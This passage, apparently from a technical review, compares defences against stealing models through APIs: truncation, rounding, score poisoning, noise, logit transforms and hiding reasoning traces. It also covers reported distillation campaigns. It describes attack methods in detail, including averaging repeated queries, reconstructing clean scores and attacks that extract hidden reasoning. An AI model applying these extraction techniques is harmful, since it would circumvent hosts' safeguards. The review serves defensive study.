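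Attacks that recover parameters depend on tiny differences between outputs, so rounding should hurt them more. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) tested this on a feed-forward block, one of the components of a language model. The attack moves an input by a small step h and estimates how sharply the output curves, a calculation that divides by h². With outputs rounded to four decimal places, the recovered weight directions matched the true ones poorly, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Raising h from 0.01 to 0.30 shrank the effect of rounding 900-fold and improved the match to 0.92. It also largely overcame a small amount of Gaussian noise. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes another attack that got past rounding by measuring slopes over longer intervals.

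### Scores that mislead a student

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, considered truncation ineffective and proposed altering the scores instead. Their defence chooses scores that turn the gradient of the student's loss as far as possible from its true direction. The host can't see the student, so it calculates the gradients with its own network. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes the altered scores as a weighted average of the true scores and a poisoning distribution.

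Suppose that in the five-class example the poisoning distribution puts all its probability on E and has a weight of 0.4. A still comes first, with 0.416, but E rises from 0.005 to 0.403. An untrained student that gives every class 0.2 would lower E's logit if trained on the true scores, but raise it if trained on the poisoned ones. The poisoning turns the gradient over the five logits by about 56 degrees. A larger weight would turn it further, but would also make E the top class.

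Orekondy and colleagues report that poisoning multiplied a copy's error rate by up to 85. That is possible only if the undefended copy was wrong on less than 1.2% of inputs, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks. The strongest settings can also take some accuracy away from the defended model. In a CIFAR-10 test in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), the defended classifier's accuracy fell from 91.56% to 89.45%.

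ADS-C, Ullah and Khojasteh's defence for classifiers, limits the alteration so that the top label never changes. The host trains a small stand-in for the copier's student, makes two copies of it, and shifts their parameters slightly in opposite directions, one to increase disagreement with the teacher and the other to reduce it. If the copy that disagrees more gives a class a higher probability than the other copy does, training a student towards that class should make the student worse. For each class, the penalty Δ is the difference between the two copies' log-probabilities divided by the size of the parameter change, and the API adds λΔ to the teacher's log-probability.

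Applying the same λ to every image works badly. With λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-100, it changed 26.1% of the top labels, and the teacher lost 12.2 points of accuracy while the student lost only 5.9. Ullah and Khojasteh therefore calculate a separate limit for each image:

λ(x) = min over rivals j of (gapⱼ − 0.05) / (Δⱼ − Δₜ)

Here t is the top class and gapⱼ is its lead over class j in logits. The minimum covers only the rivals that the penalty would bring closer, and the result can't go below zero or above the λ the host asked for. Suppose the penalties for A to E are 0, 1, 4, 8 and 10, and the host asks for λ = 1, which would let E overtake A. The lowest limit is the one for D, 3.95/8 or 0.494, so the API uses that instead.

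| What the API returns | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.693 | 0.255 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Top-2 scores | 0.693 | 0.255 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Poisoned scores | 0.416 | 0.153 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.403 |
| ADS-C scores | 0.260 | 0.156 | 0.093 | 0.247 | 0.244 |

A ranks first in all four rows. A user can see what is missing from the truncated row, but can't tell from the last two rows alone that their numbers are wrong.

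### Recovering the clean scores

A copier who knows how a host alters its scores can try to reverse the process. Tang, Dai and colleagues tested several ways to do this. One, D-DAE, trains a network to turn altered scores back into clean ones, using examples from small models the copier has built. Against prediction poisoning, it raised the accuracy of the 256-class copy from 66.20% to 80.16%.

They also designed a Bayes attack. The copier applies the defence to many possible lists of scores, finds the ones that produce the list the API returned, and averages them. Trying every possible list would take too long, so they searched only near the true scores. A real copier wouldn't know where to search, so the results may overstate how well the attack works.

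ModelGuard-S, the stronger of the ModelGuard paper's two defences, is designed to make many different lists of clean scores produce the same response. The paper proves that the mean squared error of any reconstruction of the clean scores is at least exp(2h)/(2πe) per score, where h is the uncertainty (entropy) per score that remains after the copier has seen the response. The host therefore tries to keep h high without changing the top label or letting the sum of the absolute changes to the scores exceed a set limit ε.

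The method keeps a separate list of stored responses for each top class. When a new image arrives, the API returns the first stored response within ε of the true scores. If there isn't one, it returns the true scores and stores them. Suppose the example image is the first with top class A, and a later image has scores of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. The two sets of scores are 0.70 apart, so with ε = 1 the API returns the first image's scores for both. The later image keeps its top label, but the response puts B second instead of C.

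Choosing the first match instead of the nearest keeps the response to each image the same as the list grows. With the nearest match, a copier who sent every image twice would see some responses change and learn that those images lie near a boundary between two stored responses.

The table gives the accuracy of copies under the most successful attack on each defence, with ordinary training on poisoned scores for comparison.

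| Classifier | Full scores | Poisoned, ordinary training | Poisoned, best attack | One decimal place | ModelGuard-S | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 objects | 83.00% | 66.20% | 82.80% | 81.76% | 75.17% | 75.81% |
| 200 birds | 71.28% | 49.90% | 71.16% | 66.33% | 55.56% | 53.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96% | 59.37% | 65.25% | 64.83% | 59.74% | 61.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.86% | 83.61% | 87.20% | 87.37% | 85.36% | 86.16% |

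The attacks undid almost all of the damage from poisoning, but much less from ModelGuard-S or label-only output. Poisoning mostly changes the scores in a way a copier can reverse, whereas the other two discard information. Top-k truncation also discards information, but the experiments didn't include any k between 1 and the full list.

### Labels limit what altered scores can do

If a defence keeps the top label correct, a copier can ignore the scores and train on the labels. The defence then protects the host no better than returning only labels would, however much it distorts the other scores. On the 256-class task, a copy trained normally on labels reached 72.47% accuracy, 6 points more than one trained normally on poisoned scores.

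For the same reason, ModelGuard-S can't be stronger than label-only output, although it looks stronger in three rows of the table. The best attack on label-only output sent slightly transformed versions of each photograph and averaged their labels. ModelGuard-S returns the same labels, so a copier could use that attack on it and reach at least the accuracies in the last column.

This attack also shows a limit of truncation. Sending an identical image again reveals nothing new, but averaging the answers to altered versions raised the accuracy of label-only copies by 2.7 to 5.7 points. The same averaging hardly helped a copier who had full scores, so the gain probably came from information that the single labels had left out.

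Ullah and Khojasteh measured the effect of a copier falling back on the teacher's predicted labels. The copier had the teacher's training images but not their true labels.

| Dataset | Teacher | Copy from full scores | Copy from ADS-C scores | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.07% | 47.84% | 34.51% | Not reported |

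A copier who used ADS-C's scores did much worse than one who discarded them, but discarding them lost the copier almost nothing. Label-only output would have given that copier the same result. ADS-C may still work against copiers who follow a standard recipe without checking it, as the Stingy Teacher did. Ullah and Khojasteh didn't test attacks that try to reconstruct the clean scores. They argue that such an attack would have to work out a hidden gradient, and they leave a formal analysis to future work.

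A host has to return some wrong labels to push a copy's accuracy below what it can reach from labels alone. In one variant, Ullah and Khojasteh lifted the limit on a random tenth of the images. The CIFAR-100 teacher lost 6.4 points of accuracy, and the accuracy of the copy trained on labels fell from 47.0% to 38.5%.

### Noise and repeated queries

In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept wrong labels in exchange for protection. They add independent Gaussian noise to every logit, but only for accounts the host already suspects of copying. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the probability that one class stays ahead of another is Φ(gap/(√2·σ)), where gap is the difference between their original logits and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the five-class example, A stays ahead of B 92% of the time when σ is 0.5, and 76% of the time when σ is 1.

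The same noise level σ can barely affect one model's accuracy but severely reduce that of another whose logits are closer together. Caliber therefore measures the noise as v = σ²/S², where S is the median gap between a model's top two logits. The host chooses how much accuracy the suspected account should keep, and a fitted curve gives the noise required. Across 25 combinations of image classifier and dataset, the resulting accuracy was within 1.1% of the target on average.

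They then trained students on the noisy scores. The image classifiers learned from 25,000 CIFAR-100 images that the teacher hadn't seen. The language models learned from a teacher's scores for the answer letters on 12,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | No noise | Teacher keeps 95% | Teacher keeps 85% | Teacher keeps 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 teacher, ResNet-110 | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
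| Student, ResNet-56 | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| MMLU teacher, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 68.2% | 61.2% | 53.1% |
| Student, Qwen2.5-0.5B (44.1% at the start) | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.3% | 46.4% |
| Student, Qwen2.5-3B (64.2% at the start) | 67.8% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% |

At the strongest setting, the teachers lost 17 and 19 points of accuracy, and these students lost between 5 and 10. The students lose less because the noise differs from one input to the next, and training averages some of it out. Ullah and Khojasteh's deliberate errors lowered student accuracy more for each point the teacher lost, perhaps because they push the student in a consistent direction.

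A copier can also average out the noise by sending each image M times, which divides the variance of the noise by M. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the M responses has a smaller worst-case error. A CIFAR-100 copy reached 50.0% with one query per image, 54.3% with two, 56.9% with four, 59.2% with eight and 60.4% with 16, compared with 60.5% without the defence. Undoing the noise therefore took 400,000 queries instead of 25,000.

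Truncation doesn't have this weakness, because a repeated query returns the same list. Caliber can also avoid it by using the input to determine the noise. With that change, 16 repeats left the copy at 50.3%. To get fresh noise, the copier would then have to send near-duplicates, such as slightly altered images or reworded questions.

Returning only labels, without noise, would not have protected this classifier. A copy trained on clean labels reached 60.5% accuracy, the same as one trained on clean scores. Caliber lowered the copy's accuracy only because it also made the labels wrong.

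### Altering a language model's logits

In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply a language model's logits by a matrix to reduce the information that the logits give about the input beyond what the correct next token gives. This information is a version of the quantity that Ye and colleagues measured in classifiers. A full matrix for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have ten billion entries, so they use the identity matrix plus the product of two thin matrices of rank 32.

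The matrix is trained so that the transformed logits still predict the correct next token but turn the gradient of a stand-in student away from the direction the original logits would give. By the end of training, the gradients from the original and transformed logits were about 101 degrees apart.

The matrix may not remove any information. The paper proves that the transformed logits can't contain more information about the input than the originals, but the two amounts are equal if the transformation is reversible, as it usually is for a matrix of this form. In the five-class example, a matrix that added 0.9 times A's logit to E's would raise E from 0 to 4.5, and anyone who knew the matrix could subtract the 4.5 again. A copier would first have to estimate the matrix, which no copier in the experiments tried to do. Truncation can't be reversed this way because the missing logits aren't in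 the response.

The students trained on correct worked answers and the teacher's logits, weighted equally. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, and the tests were GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems.

| Student | GSM8K, no logits | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, transformed | MATH-500, no logits | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.39% | 73.09% | 71.65% | 49.40% | 50.80% | 44.00% |
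| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.83% | 62.85% | 58.53% | 31.80% | 33.20% | 29.40% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.54% | 38.06% | 35.94% | 20.80% | 23.40% | 18.40% |

On MATH-500, every student did worse with the transformed logits than with no logits, but on GSM8K the largest student still gained 3.3 points from them. These copiers used training settings chosen for the original logits. As with the Stingy Teacher, a copier who noticed the damage could ignore the logits and lose only the benefit of having them, which was 1.4 to 4.7 points in this table.

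The paper has no top-k baseline. Nie and colleagues found a much larger loss from truncation on GSM8K, but their student models were given only the questions. The students in Fang, Zhang and colleagues' study could also learn from correct solutions, so they had less to gain from the logits.

### What honest users lose

Some customers use the top probability to detect inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. Tang, Dai and colleagues measured this detection by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. AUROC was 0.5 with label-only output, since every answer looks equally confident. ModelGuard-S kept it at 0.8 or above when ε was at most 0.75. Returning only the top-k log-probabilities would not affect this detector, even with k = 1, but renormalising the scores would distort it.

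| Defence | Information removed | Top label | Cost to honest users | What an informed copier can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k log-probabilities | Individual scores in the tail | Correct | No scores outside the top k | Use a loss suited to missing scores |
| Label-only output | All scores | Correct | No measure of confidence | Send altered versions of each input |
| Rounding | Small differences and, for probabilities, most of the tail | Correct except in ties | Less precise scores | Train on the rounded scores; use larger steps to recover parameters |
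| Prediction poisoning | Little | Wrong at some settings | Misleading scores | Reconstruct the scores or use labels |
| ModelGuard-S | Differences between similar responses | Correct | Inexact scores | Use labels |
| Caliber | Little, if the copier can average repeats | Often wrong | Lower accuracy for suspected accounts | Average repeats or near-duplicates |
| ADS-C | Not measured | Correct | Misleading scores | Use labels |
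| Logit transformation | Possibly none | Sometimes changed | Slightly lower accuracy | Ignore the logits |

In the table, an answer is "correct" if it matches the undefended model's answer. The logit transformation changes some answers because the host also generates text from the transformed logits, and the teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. Caliber harms honest customers only when the host wrongly suspects them, but the harm can then be severe. At the 75% setting, the noise changed 42.6% of the CIFAR-100 classifier's labels.

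### Why the results don't give a ranking

The three classifier defences all have results on CIFAR-100, but the copiers had such different resources that the sizes of the effects can't be compared.

| Study | Queries | Images the copier sent | Original | Copy from full scores | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, Dai and colleagues | 50,000 | Photographs from another collection | 75.11% | 65.96% | 55.54% |
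| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 25,000 | CIFAR-100 images new to the teacher | 64.0% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Ullah and Khojasteh | 50,000 | The teacher's own training images | 71.23% | 47.34% | 47.01% |

Hiding the scores reduced the copy's performance by more than 10 points in the first study and barely changed it in the other two. The choice of images probably explains much of this difference. A classifier is usually very confident about images like those it trained on, so its scores add little to the label. Unfamiliar photographs produce more varied scores. Tang, Dai and colleagues had also trained their classifiers on an extra set of unfamiliar images, because one of the rival defences required it.

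The copies also differed in size and training. Ullah and Khojasteh's student was a 20-layer network trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data) without the usual random changes to the images, which helps to explain why it reached only 47% even with full scores. That student's 17-point loss under ADS-C doesn't show that a larger network with better training would lose as much.

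## What does truncation protect when the host also returns text?

An image classifier's host mostly offers scores, whereas a language model's host mainly sells text, and many of its customers never look at a score. Hiding the scores therefore doesn't stop someone from collecting the text to copy the model, and in 2026 AI companies reported that copiers were doing this on a very large scale.

### Which hosts return scores

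In late 2025, the OpenAI and DeepSeek APIs returned 20 log-probabilities per token, but Anthropic's API returned only text. OpenAI's API still accepted a logit bias, which affected only the generated text, and Anthropic's did not accept one.

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, have tended to return less than other models. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024 without log-probabilities. The company shows customers only a summary of the steps. A list of scores for each hidden token would largely reveal the token, so a host that hides the reasoning must also hide those scores.

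*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) assumes that someone distilling a model through an API has no access to logits. This assumption fits Claude in 2025 better than it fits GPT-4o.

### What honest users lose

Most customers who use scores need only a few of them. For example, a company that sorts messages with a language model can tell it to answer "yes" or "no", add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", and compare the two totals. These tokens will normally all be among the top 20.

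A shorter list is a problem when the customer cares about an unlikely answer. Suppose the customer in the five-class example wants a person to check every image with at least a 10% chance of being D. The true chance here is 1.3%, so this image doesn't need a check, but the customer can confirm that only with some forms of output.

| What the API returns | Highest probability D could have |
|---|---|
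| All scores | 0.013, the exact value |
| Top-2 log-probabilities | 0.052 |
| Renormalised top-2 probabilities | 0.212 |
| Order of the top 2 | 0.333 |
| Label | 0.5 |

The customer can rule out D using the log-probabilities for two classes, but not once those two scores are renormalised. If the customer's threshold were 1%, even the two log-probabilities would not be enough to rule it out.

A customer who gets only text can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With 100 paid answers, the estimate of B's 25.5% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Truncation also hinders evaluation. Researchers who want to know how well a model predicts a given text need the probability of each word in it, and a list of the top 20 leaves out the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities.

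Scores from reasoning models are less useful to begin with. Suppose a model's intermediate steps lead to A in 70% of attempts and to B in the rest, and the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer the steps reached. The returned score will suggest near-certainty every time, although a second attempt could easily produce the other answer. To measure the model's uncertainty, customers have to repeat the question whether or not the host offers scores.

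### Learning from text alone

To train on text, the copier sends prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes a student to predict each token of each answer from the tokens before it. A 300-token answer supplies 300 training targets without any scores from the API.

If the teacher answers at a temperature of 0, each target token is equivalent to a classifier's label. The text is still far more useful than the same number of unrelated labels. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the student trains on a whole solution, including steps that the prompt doesn't suggest. In Nie and colleagues' mathematics experiment, generated answers transferred 96.1% of the teacher's added skill.

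Text can also be used to train a student unrelated to the teacher. Models from different developers usually divide words into tokens differently, so a copier who uses the teacher's scores has to translate them into the student's vocabulary before comparing them with the student's scores. A copier who uses text only has to split the answer into the student's own tokens.

Policymakers now use "distillation" mainly to mean prompting a model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for another, as Toner (2026) defined it in testimony to the US Senate in April.

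### Nine defences applied to text

Jiang tested whether a host can make its text harder to learn from. The teacher, the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts at a temperature of 0: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model from the same developer.

Jiang tested three kinds of defence. In the first, a separate model paraphrased every answer lightly, moderately or heavily. In the second, Jiang replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones that the teacher had written on request. The third withheld part of the text, either by removing the working or by cutting answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens.

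The tests were MATH-500, a set of competition problems; HumanEval+, with 164 Python tasks; and MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates conversations from 1 to 10. The last column shows how much each defence lowered the teacher's own scores, averaged over the three tests.

| Defence | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Loss to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | None |
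| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
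| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the worked steps was the only change that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Most of the other differences are small enough to be due to chance. On HumanEval+, for example, the best student solved four more problems than the undefended one.

Replacing some of the teacher's answers with wrong ones harmed honest users more than the copier. With 30% replaced, the teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while the student lost 1.2 points. The clearest effect on the student was a drop in its conversation ratings, which came from the same model the student had started from.

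Jiang concludes that most defences of this kind fail even against a copier who asks each question once and checks nothing. The results support this conclusion for a student that is already good. They are weaker evidence of how much the student learned from the text, because Jiang compares each student trained on defended outputs with one trained on undefended outputs. If the student had little left to learn from this teacher, its scores would have stayed about the same under any mild defence.

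The one large effect, the student's 36-point loss, probably overstates what hiding the reasoning alone would do. Stripping the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the final answer, yet the teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The procedure probably lost or garbled many of the answers, or left them in a form the test couldn't score. If so, the student was learning from damaged answers as well as from answers without working. The teacher's drop would also overstate the harm to honest users, since a reasoning model can think in private and still give a complete answer.

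A host can also interfere earlier, while the model is choosing its words. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) picks tokens that harm a student trained on the text while keeping the teacher's accuracy high. A talk on the method gives an example in which the teacher is 80% accurate and the student's accuracy falls from 62% to about 45%. That is a much bigger effect than paraphrasing had, but some worked solutions about schoolchildren's pocket money contained stray fragments of computer code. A customer would notice these, and the speaker expected that a copier could write filters to get round the defence.

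### What the reported campaigns collected

Hosts have described copying on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones |
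| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using tools as an agent |

These average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many honest developers would exceed, so a cap on each account's queries would have done little. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

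DeepSeek's requests for grading show how a copier can use text in place of token probabilities. The copier gives Claude an answer and a list of criteria, Claude writes a mark, and the copier uses the mark as the reward when training its own model. Hiding token probabilities doesn't prevent this, because the mark is in the text Claude returns.

In September, three US security agencies published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accused Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies above of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

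Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. It also lists GPT-oss-20b as a source for Moonshot AI, but OpenAI has published that model's weights, so anyone can run it and read every logit.

Neither Anthropic's post nor the agencies' summary of the copiers' tactics mentions token probabilities. The tactics in the summary are extracting written reasoning, switching between access routes when a host blocks one, and checking the quality of responses to detect countermeasures. Such checks are a problem for defences that work only if the copier doesn't look for them.

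The agencies recommend that AI companies take three immediate actions: detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers, and share intelligence with one another. None of these concerns token probabilities. Altering responses is a form of poisoning, and limiting it to suspects would spare most honest users the losses in Jiang's tests. Those tests suggest that, to work, the alterations would have to be more damaging than a scattering of wrong answers.

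Scores may go unmentioned because copiers didn't want them or because they had none to collect. The second reason is enough for Claude, whose API offered no log-probabilities in 2025. It doesn't explain the GPT-4o traffic, since copiers could have requested 20 log-probabilities per token from that model. They may have done so, and the agencies may not have thought it worth mentioning in the summary.

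### What hosts hide now

By autumn, both OpenAI and Anthropic were concentrating on the reasoning that their models write before answering. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that tried to make its models reproduce this hidden text. The operators didn't break any encryption or reach stored conversations. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests for the hidden text on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI didn't say how many of these attempts succeeded.

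Both companies have compared student models trained on full reasoning with those trained on the summaries that customers see. Anthropic trained its students on text from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The students scored 80.4% with full reasoning and 71.8% with summaries, according to the Chinese financial journalist 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

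OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which followed on 20 November, reports a similar experiment on cybersecurity. The teacher was an Astra-class model working on programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model, and one learned from summaries while the other learned from the full reasoning. OpenAI then gave both light reinforcement learning. According to 日本時事新聞, their scores depended on how many tokens they could spend on reasoning during the test.

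| Test | Reasoning budget | Stage | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | About 520,000 tokens | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | About 520,000 tokens | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | About 16,000 tokens | After | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 tokens | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | About 520,000 tokens | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

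With the largest budget, the student trained on full reasoning scored 6 to 12 points higher than the one trained on summaries. With a small budget, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, perhaps because it had learned to reason more briefly. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning limits how much ability a copier can gain.

In the same figures, the student trained on summaries scored higher on both tests after reinforcement learning than the student trained on full reasoning had scored before it. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that text easily obtainable from current APIs can improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning does, once the copier adds reinforcement learning. That conflicts with OpenAI's result at large budgets. OpenAI used only light reinforcement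 learning, and more of it might have closed the gap or widened it.

Both companies changed their models and APIs to keep the reasoning hidden. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for the reasoning, and classifiers check inputs and outputs, including the values a model passes to outside tools. Its API also ties each piece of hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. In OpenAI's own tests, automated attackers that adapted to each response had the following success rates.

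| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The two columns differ in both the model and the safeguards, so the drop isn't due to the API changes alone. Even at a success rate of 0.2%, a copier who could try millions of times would still succeed sometimes, which is why OpenAI also closes accounts. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that OpenAI closes between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week.

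Anthropic's measures are much the same. Under its "preserved thinking" feature, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with its newest models, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. 许 adds that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested a fall of about 90% to 99% in the data copiers harvested. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, makes the narrower claim that copiers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". Copiers who need only ordinary answers, which aren't reasoning tokens, may have lost much less, and a host can count only the extraction it recognises.

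These defences cause honest customers more trouble than a short list of scores does. Developers often shorten long conversations by summarising old messages or trimming tool output. On OpenAI's new models, this now discards the reasoning after the edited point, so the model has to work things out again, which takes more time and money and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI offers a tool that compresses conversations without this loss. Anthropic says its classifiers stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it charges for the ones they stop. It also says it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by turning copiers away.

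Customers also lose a way to supervise the model when the host hides its reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what an autonomous system is doing, because mistakes often show there first. Neither a summary nor a list of log-probabilities replaces the reasoning for this purpose.

### Is truncation worth having while text is for sale?

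The argument against truncation is that copiers have managed without scores. Claude's API offered none in 2025, yet companies still used a network of false accounts and millions of exchanges to collect its text. Scores also seem to add little once a student model has good text. In Fang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, they added 1.4 to 4.7 points for students trained on correct worked solutions.

The case for truncation is that it is easy to apply and, unlike the other defences, limits the log-probabilities a copier gets with the text it is already buying. A 500-token answer with 20 scores per token includes 10,000 scores, while the full distributions would include tens of millions. If Zhao and Zhu's theorems hold for real models, returning fewer scores forces a copier to send more prompts, and the hosts say they detect copiers by the volume and repetition of their prompts.

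A few points of accuracy can also matter more to a host than in an experiment. The reported copiers were trying to catch up with the best models, and a student that is almost as good as its teacher has few easier ways to gain the last points. No published test has measured how much top-20 scores help a student that already has millions of a frontier model's answers.

A host could vary k with the length of the output. A customer who sorts messages needs scores for one token, whereas someone copying the model wants them for every token of a long answer. If the host returned 20 log-probabilities for only the first token, it would serve most customers who sort messages, and a copier requesting a 500-token answer would get 20 log-probabilities instead of 10,000. The copier would still get the full text of the answer.
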